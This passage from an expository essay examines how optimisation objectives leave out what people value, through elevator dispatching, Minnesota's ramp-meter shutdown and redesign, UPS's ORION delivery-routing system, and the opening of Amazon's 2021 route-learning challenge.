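Passengers may also value knowing which car is coming. In most conventional systems, the dispatcher re-evaluates its assignments several times a second and signals the car only as it slows down. Siikonen reports that Japanese systems commit to a car at once and announce it, so that people have time to walk to the right door, which they find pleasant. The dispatcher then cannot change the assignment when new calls arrive. If the objective counts only waiting time, announcing the car early is a restriction with no benefit.

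### Six elevators in Amsterdam

*Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, 2025) simulated the six elevators and 15 floors of a building at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It reconstructed the traffic from button presses there in June 2023 and estimated the size of each group of passengers from earlier research. When someone pressed a landing button, the learned dispatcher could send one, two or three cars. As in the 1995 experiment, cars had to stop where riders asked and finish their calls in one direction before reversing.

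The researchers balanced the rewards against each other by hand:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A passenger is waiting or riding | −0.1 per second |
| A car is moving | −0.1 per second |
| A passenger boards | +2 |
| A passenger arrives | +2 |
| A car stops for a call but is full | −10 |

The reward function therefore penalises a second of one car's movement as much as a second of one person's time, and stopping with a full car as much as 100 seconds of one person's time. The rewards for boarding and arriving are the same for every passenger and mainly give the program earlier feedback. Unlike Crites and Barto, the Amsterdam researchers included the ride and a rough measure of energy use. But they dropped the extra weight on long waits, so one person waiting 60 seconds counts the same as ten people waiting six seconds each. A stop on the way adds no penalty beyond the time it takes.

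Their main baseline was the estimated-time-to-destination rule, which many elevators from the manufacturer ThyssenKrupp use. For each car e, it computes

Cost(e) = ETD(e) + Σₚ Delay(e, p)

where ETD(e) is the new passenger's estimated time to the destination and Delay(e, p) is the delay to each passenger p whom the car is already serving. The car with the lowest cost gets the call. This rule outperformed five simpler ones, such as sending the closest car or the least busy one. A rule with fixed zones did worse than picking cars at random, which the researchers blamed on their own simplistic version of it.

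The learned dispatcher beat the time-to-destination rule by about two seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%, but used more energy. Most of the gain came from sending extra cars. When limited to one car per call, as the rule is, the dispatcher was only slightly better, with similar waits and energy use. Allowing three cars gave slightly worse results than allowing two.

The learned dispatcher sent fewer cars per call when the building was busy. In quieter periods it used the elevators' spare capacity to shorten waits. *Reducing Energy Consumption by an Optimization Algorithm in Elevator Group Control* instead describes a dispatcher that saves energy when demand is low.

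Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet did not test their system on real passengers. They wrote that it would need rules for fires and out-of-service cars before anyone could assess how it performs in the building.

### Learned and tuned dispatchers in service

Other recent comparisons also come from simulations. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a single-elevator task in which the learned controllers keep passengers waiting less than the rule-based ones do, but the task's score measures only waiting. *Application of Fuzzy-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Artificial Intelligence for Elevator Group Control* reports better performance than existing methods.

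Software has improved service in real buildings. Siikonen's 1997 report describes an office building where calls were answered much faster after a control that learned daily traffic patterns replaced an old electronic one. According to Siikonen's later review, waits in New York skyscrapers fell by more than half when software replaced their relay boards. But these projects replaced outdated equipment, and although the 1997 control learned to forecast traffic, its designers still specified how to allocate the cars.

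The closest thing to a direct test comes from Otis. In *Next Generation Dispatching at Otis*, Morales and Hsu, who both work for the company, describe a dispatcher with hundreds of adjustable parameters. Tuning these by hand is tedious, so Otis tunes them automatically on a virtual copy of the building's elevators. Morales and Hsu compared tuned settings with baseline ones using six weeks of morning traffic from an office building, with more than 70,000 passenger calls. One group of settings cut the share of journeys longer than 90 seconds from 14.4% to 7.5%. Another, tuned for waiting, cut the average wait from 14.9 seconds to 11.9. Morales and Hsu do not make clear whether passengers rode under the new settings or the virtual copy replayed their calls, and they do not say how carefully the baseline had been tuned.

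No published trial appears to compare a learned dispatcher with a well-tuned conventional one in an occupied building. Learned dispatchers generally outperformed conventional ones in simulation, and there is no evidence that they did worse in service. A building owner could run such a trial by alternating the two dispatchers weekly, but would also need to have passengers asked about the ride.

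## Freeway ramp meters in Minnesota

In the autumn of 2000, Minnesota switched off the ramp meters around Minneapolis and St. Paul for an eight-week trial. A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a freeway entrance that lets cars join a few at a time. The meters made the freeways faster and safer, as their engineers intended, but many drivers resented them. The engineers measured success without counting the time people spent waiting on the ramps.

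### How holding cars back raises flow

Cars often reach a ramp in bunches, and a meter spaces them out so they can merge without making others brake. Meters also keep the number of cars approaching a bottleneck just below what it can carry, because a freeway carries fewer cars once traffic becomes stop-and-go.

Suppose a bottleneck carries 6,000 cars an hour in smooth traffic and 5,400 in stop-and-go traffic. In one hour, 5,500 cars approach on the freeway and another 600 arrive on a ramp. Without a meter, traffic breaks down and 700 cars are still queuing at the end of the hour. A meter that admits 500 cars an hour from the ramp keeps traffic smooth and leaves only 100 cars queuing. But all 100 are on the ramp, and the last will wait 12 minutes.

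The total time that drivers spend can be written as

T = F + wR

where F is time on the freeway, R is time waiting at ramps, and w is how much a minute of waiting counts compared with a minute of driving. The meter in the example reduces F and increases R. The formula adds up everyone's minutes, so it takes no account of who does the waiting.

The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) first tested ramp meters in 1969. By 2000 it had about 430 on 210 miles of freeway, according to Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation*. David Levinson, then a transport researcher at the University of Minnesota, writes in Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* that the engineers watched the freeway's flow and speed and did not consider ramp delay an important metric. In effect, they monitored F and set w to zero. By his account, they reasoned that if meters raised both flow and speed,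 total delay must be falling, because more cars on the freeway meant fewer on slower streets.

The engineers knew what they were leaving out. In 1999, the chief ramp-meter engineer told the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* that drivers with no faster route should "change jobs or change houses".

### Why the legislature intervened

By the late 1990s, waits at some ramps had reached 20 minutes or more. *Study of highway ramp meters* (Williams, 1999) summarised for state legislators a bill that would have suspended metering for a month that October. Dick Day, a state senator from the rural town of Owatonna, campaigned to shut the meters off altogether. MnDOT's engineers thought a shutdown would be "catastrophic", and the department commissioned three university studies, hoping to avoid one.

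The legislature ordered a shutdown anyway in May 2000. *Laws of Minnesota for 2000* (Minnesota Legislature, 2000) required the transportation commissioner to set every meter to flashing yellow, for a period the commissioner chose, and to report on traffic flow and safety. It did not require the report to cover how long people waited or which drivers benefited.

### Eight weeks without meters

MnDOT hired the consulting firm Cambridge Systematics for a study costing $651,600, and appointed two committees to guide it. The consultants collected data for five weeks with the meters on, starting on 11 September. MnDOT announced the shutdown date on 9 October and switched the meters to flashing yellow a week later, and the consultants then collected data for another five weeks. They studied four freeway corridors in detail and interviewed about 1,500 travellers by telephone, half before the shutdown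 and half during it.

Without meters, a nine-mile freeway trip that had taken about 12 minutes took 2.5 minutes (22%) longer. In peak conditions the freeways carried 14% less traffic, measured in vehicle miles. Waits at the ramps, which had averaged 2.3 minutes, almost disappeared.

Crashes on the metered freeways and ramps rose from 261 to 476. The days were getting shorter and the weather worse, and the consultants estimated from earlier years' records that there would have been 377 crashes even with the meters on. They therefore attributed a 26% increase to the shutdown. This estimate depends heavily on the seasonal correction, since the study had no comparison region where metering stayed the same. But it is in line with eight other evaluations of ramp meters, which found an average reduction in crashes of 32%.

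Cambridge Systematics then estimated what the meters were worth to the whole region in a year:

| Effect of the meters | Amount per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved, after subtracting ramp waits | 25,121 hours | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay avoided | 2.58 million hours | $25.4 million |
| Crashes avoided | 1,041 | $18.2 million |
| Pollution avoided | 1,161 tons | $4.1 million |
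| Extra fuel used | 5.5 million gallons | −$8.0 million |
| Total | | $40.0 million |

The meters cost about $2.6 million a year to provide and run, so they were a good investment by this reckoning. But the net saving of 25,121 hours was surprisingly small. It equals about 650,000 waits of 2.3 minutes, or roughly six such waits per meter each working day. Far more cars than that used the ramps, so the time drivers gained on the freeway must have barely exceeded the time they lost on the ramps. The consultants had set w to one, and a slightly higher value would have turned the saving into a loss.

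The largest item, unexpected delay, is also the least certain. It is valued at about a hundred times the travel time saved. In *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, Zhang and Levinson studied several of the same region's freeways in the afternoon peak and estimated that the benefit from steadier travel times was only about 37% of the benefit from shorter ones. Without this item, the meters are still worth about $14.6 million a year, mainly because they prevent crashes.

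### Who waited and who gained

Only 54% of peak-period travellers in the four corridors routinely met a working meter. The rest used carpool lanes that bypassed the signals, met meters that were flashing yellow, or joined the freeway outside the metered area. Those who joined outside the area could benefit from the faster traffic without waiting at a meter. Day's constituents in Owatonna, which lies beyond the meters, probably did so when they drove into the city.

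Drivers on long trips also had more freeway miles to make up the time they lost on the ramp. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found that meters on Highway 169 helped people travelling more than three exits and hurt those travelling three or fewer. *Ramp Meters on Trial* (Levinson and Zhang, 2006) concluded that metering may not improve trip times once ramp delays are included, which casts doubt on the engineers' inference that a faster freeway means less delay overall.

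Zhang and Levinson's *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering* found that the meters led people to put off short non-work trips until the meters were off. These people avoided the queues, so the average ramp wait does not include the inconvenience of changing their plans.

Drivers' opinions of the shutdown followed the same pattern. Those surveyed on Interstate 494 had long commutes, averaging 45 minutes, and 54% said their trips took longer without meters, while 26% said they were shorter. On Interstate 35W, where drivers reported the longest ramp waits, 42% said their trips were shorter and 30% said longer.

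### What drivers objected to

About 80% of people in the region wanted metering in some form, both before and during the shutdown, but satisfaction with the existing system fell. In the random sample, support for keeping the system as it was fell from 24% to 8%, while support for modifying it rose from 55% to 69%. Support for closing it permanently barely changed, from 21% to 23%.

Drivers reported waits about twice as long as the measured peak-period average, an overestimate that Cambridge Systematics considered typical of waiting in general. On average, people in the random sample said they would wait five minutes before wishing they had taken another route. In focus groups, people said they would rather keep moving slowly than sit at a meter. They could leave a congested freeway at the next exit, but they were stuck once they had joined a long ramp queue. The study's calculation of benefits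 did not include this loss of control.

Many also complained that the waits were unpredictable. Drivers on two of the four corridors rated their travel times as significantly more predictable with the meters off, although the consultants' measurements showed that freeway times had become much less predictable. The drivers were judging the whole journey, and for some the wait at the ramp had been the least predictable part.

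Drivers also disliked waiting when freeway traffic seemed to be moving well, but this complaint is harder to interpret. In some cases traffic was probably moving well because the meters were holding cars back, so the wait was useful. In others the meter may have been unnecessary, which would be a fault even if the only goal was freeway speed. MnDOT seems to have accepted that some meters were unnecessary. When it restored metering in December 2000, it planned to leave off 60 of the 273 morning meters and 63 of the 329 evening ones, according to Minnesota Daily's *Improving traffic*.

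The long waits at busy ramps are the clearest case of an omitted value. The meters there worked as intended and freeway traffic moved faster, so bad data or a faulty traffic model cannot explain why people objected.

### The redesign and its price

Cambridge Systematics recommended that MnDOT balance efficiency against safety and "public consensus regarding queue length at meters". As a stopgap, MnDOT ran the remaining meters for only four hours a day and made the lights change faster. It later adopted a strategy that limits waits to four minutes, which puts a value into the system as a constraint.

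In the earlier example, the meter admits 500 cars an hour, so a four-minute cap on waits limits the queue to 33 cars. The queue grows by 100 cars an hour and reaches that limit after 20 minutes. The meter must then admit cars as fast as they arrive, and the bottleneck breaks down unless meters at other ramps hold back more traffic.

The published measurements of weaker metering's effect on traffic come from the stopgap period, before the four-minute cap. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that between 2000 and 2001, freeway speeds fell and travel times rose, each by 5 to 10%. Traffic flow and safety stayed below pre-shutdown levels. Other changes over the year may have contributed, but weaker metering would be expected to have these effects.

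People nevertheless preferred the slower system. Support for a permanent shutdown fell from 21% before the trial to 14% in autumn 2001, which the U.S. Department of Transportation attributed to the limits on waiting. Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation*, which contains the 2001 survey, shows that average satisfaction with the meters rose from 5.0 to 6.1 out of 10. But respondents also reported spending 24 minutes on the freeway, up from 20 before the shutdown, and gave the predictability of their travel times its lowest rating in the three surveys.

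The same survey asked respondents to rate letting waits grow again, up to a maximum of six minutes. They gave this 3.9 out of 10, slightly less than the 4.2 they gave to shutting down every meter permanently. A year earlier, people had said they would tolerate waits of about five minutes. By 2001 waits were negligible, and the question described the six-minute limit as a possible increase, so some respondents may have been objecting to losing the shorter waits they had just gained. The consultants cautioned that people might still accept a smaller increase.

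### What is a minute on the ramp worth?

A controller that balances waiting against driving needs a value for w. Levinson and his colleagues tried to measure w in two ways, studying University of Minnesota employees who drove to work.

In the first, 69 people looked at trips described on a computer screen, rated each from one to seven, and then ranked them. The researchers used the rankings of one set of trips to estimate how much each extra minute reduced a trip's appeal. The coefficients were −1.404 for a minute on the ramp and −0.854 for a minute on the freeway, so w was 1.404/0.854, or about 1.64. *Weighting waiting* (Levinson, Harder and colleagues, 2004) gave the range as 1.6 to 1.7.

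In the second, other employees sat in a real car surrounded by screens. They waited at a simulated meter for up to six minutes and then drove about ten miles, in traffic that the researchers made lighter when the wait was longer. One set of trips was designed to take 20 minutes in total, however the time was divided. The ratings appear in the full report, Levinson, Harder and colleagues' *Ramp Meter Delays, Freeway Congestion, and Driver Acceptance* (2005):

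| Planned trip | Survey rating | Simulator rating | Weighted time if w = 1.64 | Weighted time if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait, 20 min driving | 3.69 | 3.77 | 20.0 min | 20.0 min |
| 2 min wait, 18 min driving | 3.46 | 4.45 | 21.3 min | 19.2 min |
| 4 min wait, 16 min driving | 3.15 | 4.13 | 22.6 min | 18.4 min |
| 6 min wait, 14 min driving | 2.42 | 4.55 | 23.8 min | 17.6 min |

Survey respondents rated the six-minute wait lowest, while people in the simulator rated it highest. The simulator results suggest an upper limit on w, the weight given to waiting time relative to driving time, but not a precise value. The drive took 15.6 minutes on average after the six-minute wait and 19.6 with no wait. For someone who minimises weighted time and prefers the six-minute wait, 6w + 15.6 < 19.6, so w must be below 0.67. The last column of the table uses 0.6 as an illustration.

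Suppose a controller must choose between the first and last trips in the table. If every minute counts equally, they tie at 20 minutes. With the survey's weight, the wait on the ramp makes the trip feel almost four minutes longer, so the controller should let the car go at once. With the illustrative simulator weight, the wait makes the trip feel more than two minutes shorter, so the controller should hold the car for the full six minutes. More accurate optimisation would not resolve this conflict, because it comes from the choice of weight.

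The simulator ratings in the table differ only modestly, and when the same people ranked the four trips, the differences were not statistically significant. Survey and simulator ratings differed much more for another set of trips, in which waiting also shortened the journey. Survey respondents gave a trip with six minutes of waiting and ten of driving the lowest rating in the set, 2.84. People in the simulator gave it the highest, 5.55, and rated a trip with no wait and 20 minutes of driving 3.27.

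A third simulator experiment helps explain what people were reacting to. The road was always clear and the trips differed in distance, so a longer wait came with a shorter drive. People now preferred not to wait. The drivers in the earlier experiments seem to have disliked heavy traffic more than waiting at the ramp, and a minute of waiting seems to have no fixed value relative to a minute of driving. The survey had only listed driving times, so respondents did not experience the congestion.

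Levinson and colleagues suggested several other reasons for the conflict. Local news coverage had been hostile to ramp meters, which may have biased the survey. In the simulator, people met the congestion after the wait, so it may have been fresher in their minds when they gave their ratings. This is less clearly a bias, since real commuters also wait before they meet the traffic. The participants also had no destination of their own to reach, and the traffic may have been worse than what they were used to. In the experiment with equal planned times, 23 of the 72 participants had to stop because of simulator sickness, and technical faults spoiled another 17 sessions.

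A single weight may also be the wrong way to represent how much people dislike waiting on the ramp. Zhang, Xie and Levinson (2007) concluded in *Illusion of Motion*, another analysis of survey rankings, that each minute on the ramp is more onerous as the wait gets longer. People tolerated delays of less than five minutes fairly well, but long delays could feel up to 12 times as onerous as time in motion. The researchers proposed that freeway controllers minimise perceived travel time. Their weights also came from hypothetical trips, so they do not resolve the conflict with the simulator.

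The shutdown let people experience their own commutes both with and without the meters. Most did not want the old waits back, even though freeway traffic had become slower, which fits the survey results better than the simulator results. But some of the old waits were much longer than six minutes, and drivers on Interstate 494, whose trips suffered most without the meters, became more favourable to metering. Before using any of these results to set w, a designer would need to know how long the waits were, how bad the avoided traffic was, and whether the people questioned had experienced either.

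## UPS delivery routes

The engineers who set out to optimise UPS delivery routes in 2003 had a harder problem than the Minnesota engineers, who knew that their meters made people wait. Much of what made a UPS route good existed only in the habits of drivers, loaders and planners. The UPS engineers' first program found cheap routes that drivers could not use. They rescued the project, called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), by building part of the old routes into the new objective.

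### The base route

In the 1970s UPS planned its deliveries on paper. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), all five of whom worked at UPS, describe the method in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. Industrial engineers divided the area around each depot into loops, each with enough work for three to five vans. They arranged all the streets in a loop into one continuous path, called the base route, with a morning half and an afternoon half. The engineers designed the route to keep travel short, reach businesses early and avoid congestion, and they usually left it in place for two years or more.

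Everyone at the depot worked from the same base route. The local planner cut it into territories, giving each van a piece of the morning half and a piece of the afternoon half. Loaders memorised it and shelved packages in roughly the order in which the driver would pass the addresses. Drivers did not follow it strictly, because it included a stop on every street, which no day required, and did not account for deliveries that UPS had promised by a certain hour. UPS therefore taught drivers to use their judgement. A driver would look at the first few packages, work out an order, rearrange them if necessary, deliver them, then repeat this with the next few.

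A regular delivery order preserved benefits without anyone having to list them. Drivers wasted little time searching the shelves, shops knew roughly when to expect the van, and a driver could avoid a school when its classes ended. But UPS also discouraged drivers from using the judgement it taught them. Jeff Winters, who headed operations research there, told Nautilus that the company held drivers accountable for how closely they followed the prescribed order and "coached and counseled" those who strayed, which he called a "dumb rule".

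In 2003 UPS began to computerise the old method. Labels showed loaders which shelf to use, and a handheld computer listed the day's stops in base-route order. UPS estimated that by 2011 this had cut travel by 85 million miles a year.

### The first optimiser

ORION's designers began with a standard puzzle, the travelling-salesman problem with time windows. It asks for the cheapest order in which to visit a list of stops when the driver must reach some of them between set hours. Planners would still decide which packages went into which van, and the program would only put the stops in order. In slightly simplified notation, it minimised

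Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + w Σ Wₖ + Σ ℓₖLₖ

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if the driver goes straight from stop i to stop j and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of serving i and driving to j, in driver time and mileage. Wₖ is the time spent waiting for stop k's window to open, Lₖ is how late the driver reaches it, and w and ℓₖ are the penalties for each. No term depends on the order the driver followed yesterday or on where the packages sit in the van.

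An exact solution would have taken too long, because UPS knows a van's full list of stops only when the loaders have finished, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. One idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year. The team therefore used local search, which starts from a complete route and looks for small changes that lower the cost.

Laboratory tests indicated that optimised routes would produce savings. In field tests, a team of researchers, industrial engineers and operations staff took the stops from a real route, optimised them on a tablet and followed the new route in a car, simulating each delivery. If traffic made them miss a time window, the tablet recalculated the rest of the route. After several months and many improvements, the team concluded that UPS drivers could not use the routes. The company halted the tests and gave the team 12 months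 to prove the idea or shut the project down.

### Omitted values and wrong maps

The clearest omission from the objective was a shop's preference for getting its stock in the morning when UPS had not promised it a delivery time. UPS drivers usually delivered to businesses early in the day and returned at the end to collect outgoing packages. The program often scheduled both for the end of the day, presumably because one visit costs less than two. Giving every business a time window was difficult and caused other problems.

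The objective also left out day-to-day regularity. *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver* (Rosenbush and Stevens, Wall Street Journal, 2015) reports that customers who receive packages daily do not want the van at ten one morning and at five the next afternoon. It also mentions customers waiting for frozen food, who need it quickly even if another order of stops is cheaper. This is almost the same omission the fifth-grader noticed in Santilli's errand exercise.

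Drivers had trouble finding packages because loaders still filled the shelves in base-route order, so a driver who followed a very different order had to dig for each package. The objective included the driver's time, but it treated the time at each stop as fixed, regardless of what the driver had delivered before it. This made it a faulty model of the work even for UPS's aim of saving minutes. It also left out how tiring and frustrating it is for drivers to dig through a load.

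The maps put customers in the wrong places, and the distances and travel times in the data did not match the real ones. Jack Levis, who managed the project, blamed the maps for the failure in an interview with Zicari (2017), *Big Data at UPS. Interview with Jack Levis*, as Ranga Nuggehalli, UPS's principal scientist, had done when he spoke to Nautilus. But Levis told Rosenbush and Stevens that the project nearly died in 2007 because it "kept spitting out answers that we couldn't implement", and Rosenbush and Stevens blamed too little regard for drivers and customers. The team corrected the maps and changed the objective during the same months, so its results cannot show how much each change contributed, although accurate maps alone would not have moved the business deliveries back to the morning.

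In Santilli's terms, many of these routes were feasible but not implementable. They met the program's constraints, but a driver with a loaded van could not carry them out. Human planners seldom produced routes that were far from implementable, because they started from routes that people already drove. The program had no such starting point. Wrong maps cause a different failure, in which the program classes an infeasible route as feasible.

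### Finding out what a good route was

When the team looked for the missing requirements, it found that UPS had been delivering packages for about a century with what Levis described to Zicari as "many guidelines but few rules" for a good route. BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study by a sustainability consultancy that interviewed UPS staff, recounts that the developers at first stuck to the company's prescribed rules and got routes that drivers could not follow. They made progress when they re-examined what good drivers did.

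Nuggehalli asked Santilli to describe a perfect route. The team picked one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map, collected several days of stops and began to build routes by hand. They used a computer game in which the player chooses the next customer and the program optimises the remaining stops and shows the total cost. Discussions were sometimes heated. Operations researchers treated the task as a travelling-salesman problem, while industrial engineers judged each route by UPS's established methods. Everyone agreed that routes needed some consistency, but nobody could define it, and progress stopped for a time. The team spent months on the Lancaster route before adding a few more. Comparing the handmade routes led them to include the base route in the calculation.

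They did this by limiting each customer's position in the day's order. They mapped past deliveries onto the base route and noted where each customer would have fallen. Because different addresses receive packages each day, the same customer might come third on one day and tenth on another. From these positions they got an earliest usual position aₖ and a latest usual position bₖ for each customer k. A planner could then adjust these bounds, for example before Christmas, when the van is packed tightly and the day's route may need to follow the base route closely.

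The team made the bounds soft constraints, so the program could break them at a price. If Dₖ is the customer's actual position, the objective gains the term

Σ [pₖ⁻ max(0, aₖ − Dₖ) + pₖ⁺ max(0, Dₖ − bₖ)]

where pₖ⁻ and pₖ⁺ are the penalties for each position too early or too late. The researchers call these limits consistency constraints. Other studies of vehicle routing use "consistency" for sending the same driver to a customer or delivering similar quantities each time. ORION's constraints concern the time of arrival, and the planners' fixed territories continued to match drivers with familiar customers.

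The team also had to account for safety. The cheapest route along a busy street may zigzag from one side to the other, but UPS trains drivers to finish one side first. The team added a penalty for travelling between two stops whenever the trip would involve unsafe behaviour, which discouraged both zigzags and left turns across traffic.

### A bound that changes the route

An invented example shows how a position bound works. A van has packages for a pharmacy and two houses, A and B. The depot is 2 miles from A, 3 from B and 4 from the pharmacy. The pharmacy is 2 miles from each house, and the houses are 3 miles apart. The base route visits the pharmacy first, then A, then B. In past deliveries, the pharmacy always came first, so its latest usual position is 1, while the houses may come anywhere. Each position past the bound adds a penalty of p miles to the route's length.

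| Order of stops | Miles driven | Pharmacy's position | Cost if p = 1 | Cost if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pharmacy, B | 9 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| B, pharmacy, A | 9 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Pharmacy, B, A | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| A, B, pharmacy | 11 | 3 | 13 | 17 |
| Pharmacy, A, B (base route) | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| B, A, pharmacy | 12 | 3 | 14 | 18 |

With no bound, the program chooses one of the nine-mile routes and delivers to the pharmacy later. A one-mile penalty doesn't change this, because visiting the pharmacy second saves two miles. Once p exceeds 2, the program chooses the route that goes to the pharmacy, then B, then A. This route keeps the pharmacy's early delivery and is one mile shorter than the base route, but two miles longer than the nine-mile routes.

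A hard constraint would produce the same route on an ordinary day. But if the pharmacy opened an hour late, a hard constraint would make the driver wait at the door, whereas a soft one would let the program send the van to a house first and accept the penalty. Choosing p means deciding how much driving a regular delivery is worth. Levis described this to Rosenbush and Stevens as knowing "when to give up a penny to make the results more stable".

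A customer's position in the order is a proxy for an expected delivery time, an easily found package and whatever else the base route had protected, so the team did not have to identify each benefit separately. Bounding that position is a way of staying near a reference policy, in this case the base route. (Amazon later held a contest for algorithms that could learn what its drivers know from their routes.) The proxy is imperfect because the tenth stop comes later in the day when the first nine have many packages. A bound based on past routes also preserves their mistakes along with their useful habits.

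In October 2007, after about ten months of testing, the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether UPS had spent years telling drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

### What UPS gained

The first full trial covered a depot in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Its overall results did not improve until extra staff had corrected the data and trained the drivers and managers. UPS then tested ten more depots before expanding. The number of drivers using ORION rose from 1,697 in 2012 to 55,000 in 2016, almost the whole American delivery force. Holland and colleagues put the cost of developing and deploying it at $295 million. They reported savings of $320 million up to December 2015 and expected $300 to $400 million a year at full deployment, along with 100 million fewer miles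 driven.

BSR gives an average reduction of six to eight miles a day per route and values one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, which multiplies out to exactly the expected savings of $300 to $400 million a year. The savings figures therefore measure how well ORION did on something close to its original objective, and give little indication of whether drivers or customers were better off. A finance group inside UPS with no stake in the project verified the savings, but no outside evaluation did.

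The algorithm's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the rollout. Before a depot could start, it had to update its time-and-motion data and check its base routes. Correcting the maps and data and training the driver took about six days per route, down from an initial estimate of 17. BSR attributes more than three-quarters of the project's cost to testing and deployment. This work might have improved a depot's performance somewhat even without the optimiser. Early in the rollout, performance fell sharply after the deployment teams left, because local managers kept comparing each route with its own past instead of with the best available order. New performance measures were part of the fix, and Holland and colleagues found that depots continued to improve in their second year and later.

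They also found that ORION's adjustments to the base route were, on average, better than the drivers' own. Much of the gain came from reducing repeat visits. On one route, the driver had been delivering in two neighbourhoods twice a day. ORION visited each of them once and served a third neighbourhood more efficiently, saving 30 miles. No driver can compare thousands of possible orders for 150 stops, however well they know the streets. Planners who studied ORION's output also began to correct faults in the base routes, which saved more. The old system had kept deliveries regular and the van orderly, but it had also wasted a great deal of driving.

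ORION's builders admitted that it missed things a person would easily notice, that some drivers could beat it, and that a small share of drivers and managers still disliked it.

### What drivers and their union objected to

Some drivers welcomed the help. Tim Ahn, a driver of 20 years in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, told Rosenbush and Stevens that ORION had him do things in the morning he would not have thought of, which saved miles later. Another driver, who asked for anonymity, said a colleague with a rural route saved more than 20 miles a day, but his own city routes had grown longer after UPS combined several into fewer. Planners still assigned packages to vans then, so the longer routes probably reflect their decisions more than ORION's ordering of the stops. The unnamed driver also complained of more left turns and more reversing, which UPS teaches drivers to avoid. A UPS spokeswoman replied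 that ORION did not direct drivers to break safety rules and that drivers should use their own judgement.

*Meet ORION* (2014), a critical guide from Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the drivers' union, lists further problems. Some were map errors, such as instructions to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. Others concerned the load, because on many routes drivers have to deliver bulky packages early to have room to move inside the van. The guide also warns drivers that they might never run their route the same way twice. ORION's objective included consistency by then, so if drivers still found their routes erratic, the value may have been wrongly weighted rather than omitted, with bounds that were too wide or penalties that were too low.

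Drivers found it especially strange to pass a house and return to it hours later. Levis told Transport Topics, in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, that stopping the first time could rule out a more efficient choice later or put a promised delivery time at risk. An anonymous, undated web guide for drivers, *mistakes to look for in orion*, says that some of these houses are on dead-end rural roads with numbers that face only incoming traffic, so the driver can't read them on the way back. It also says that ORION mixes up streets without saving any miles.

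The same guide gives drivers a workaround. If a group of streets works best in the established order, they can ask managers to mark the streets as one-way on ORION's map, which forces the program to keep that order. This adds the missing preference by falsifying the map data. It may work for those streets, but anyone who later checks the map will find what looks like an ordinary error and may correct it.

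The most persistent dispute was over how managers used ORION's output. According to TDU, the company wanted drivers to follow the prescribed order 85% of the time, and managers called in those who fell short or drove more miles than ORION had projected. BSR confirms that UPS used the share of time on an ORION route as an early sign of a successful deployment. Such a target resembles the old rule that Winters had called dumb, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's advice to use judgement. A driver who departs from the order to unload a bulky package, or to avoid a street full of schoolchildren, is accounting for something the objective leaves out, but a compliance score counts the departure against her.

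The union responded through its contract, which at the time included a clause, quoted in Nautilus, protecting drivers from being "discharged based solely on information received from GPS or any successor system". TDU objected that the company could still dismiss people on such evidence in cases of "dishonesty". The tentative agreement of 2023 went further. It bars any discipline based solely on technology and requires UPS to meet the union at least 45 days before a proposed change in technology, according to the Teamsters' *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023). These clauses limit what a manager can do with the numbers the route objective produces, but they do not change the objective.

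### Changes since 2016

In 2016, ORION set the order of stops before the driver left in the morning. UPS added turn-by-turn directions in 2019, which guide drivers to places hidden from the street, such as loading docks. In January 2020, UPS announced that ORION would also recalculate routes during the day as traffic, pickups and delivery orders changed. By then the system covered more than 66,000 routes in the United States, Canada and Europe.

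Supply Chain Dive reported in June 2021 that 97% of the vans using ORION had the new version, which had cut a further two to four miles per driver. Nuggehalli's *Operations Research at UPS* (INFORMS, 2021) values a saving of one mile per driver per day at $60 million a year, so the further saving would be worth $120 to $240 million a year. Levis told Zicari in 2017 that ORION would eventually decide which driver served which customer, a choice the original project had deliberately left to planners. In June 2026 UPS's *Proof Over Promises* described a network with AI "embedded across planning, routing and execution", but did not mention ORION.

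Recalculating the route during the day addresses one of the drivers' early complaints, that a fixed plan could not allow for closed roads and accidents. But it may also make drivers dig for packages again, because the packages stay where the loaders shelved them in the morning even when the delivery order changes.

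## Amazon's attempt to learn routes from its drivers

The UPS team spent months working out by hand what made a delivery route good. In 2021 Amazon tried to learn the same thing from data. Together with MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, it released thousands of routes its drivers had driven and offered $175,000 in prizes to the teams that best predicted how an experienced driver would order a new set of stops. Making a route shorter improved a team's score only if it also brought the route closer to the driver's.

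Amazon already had software that planned routes for safety, efficiency and other goals, but drivers often departed from its plans. Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models* explained that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where and when they can park, and which stops they can serve together. Existing models left these things out. The organisers' description of the data, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), called this the drivers' tacit knowledge. A program that copied good drivers might preserve that knowledge without anyone having to list it.

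### The routes and the score

The training data covered 6,112 routes that drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston, with an average of 148 stops each. For every route, contestants got approximate locations, travel times between all pairs of stops, package sizes, some delivery-time targets, and the order in which the driver made the stops. Each stop also had a zone label, such as A-2.1E. The data did not include the route that Amazon's software had proposed.

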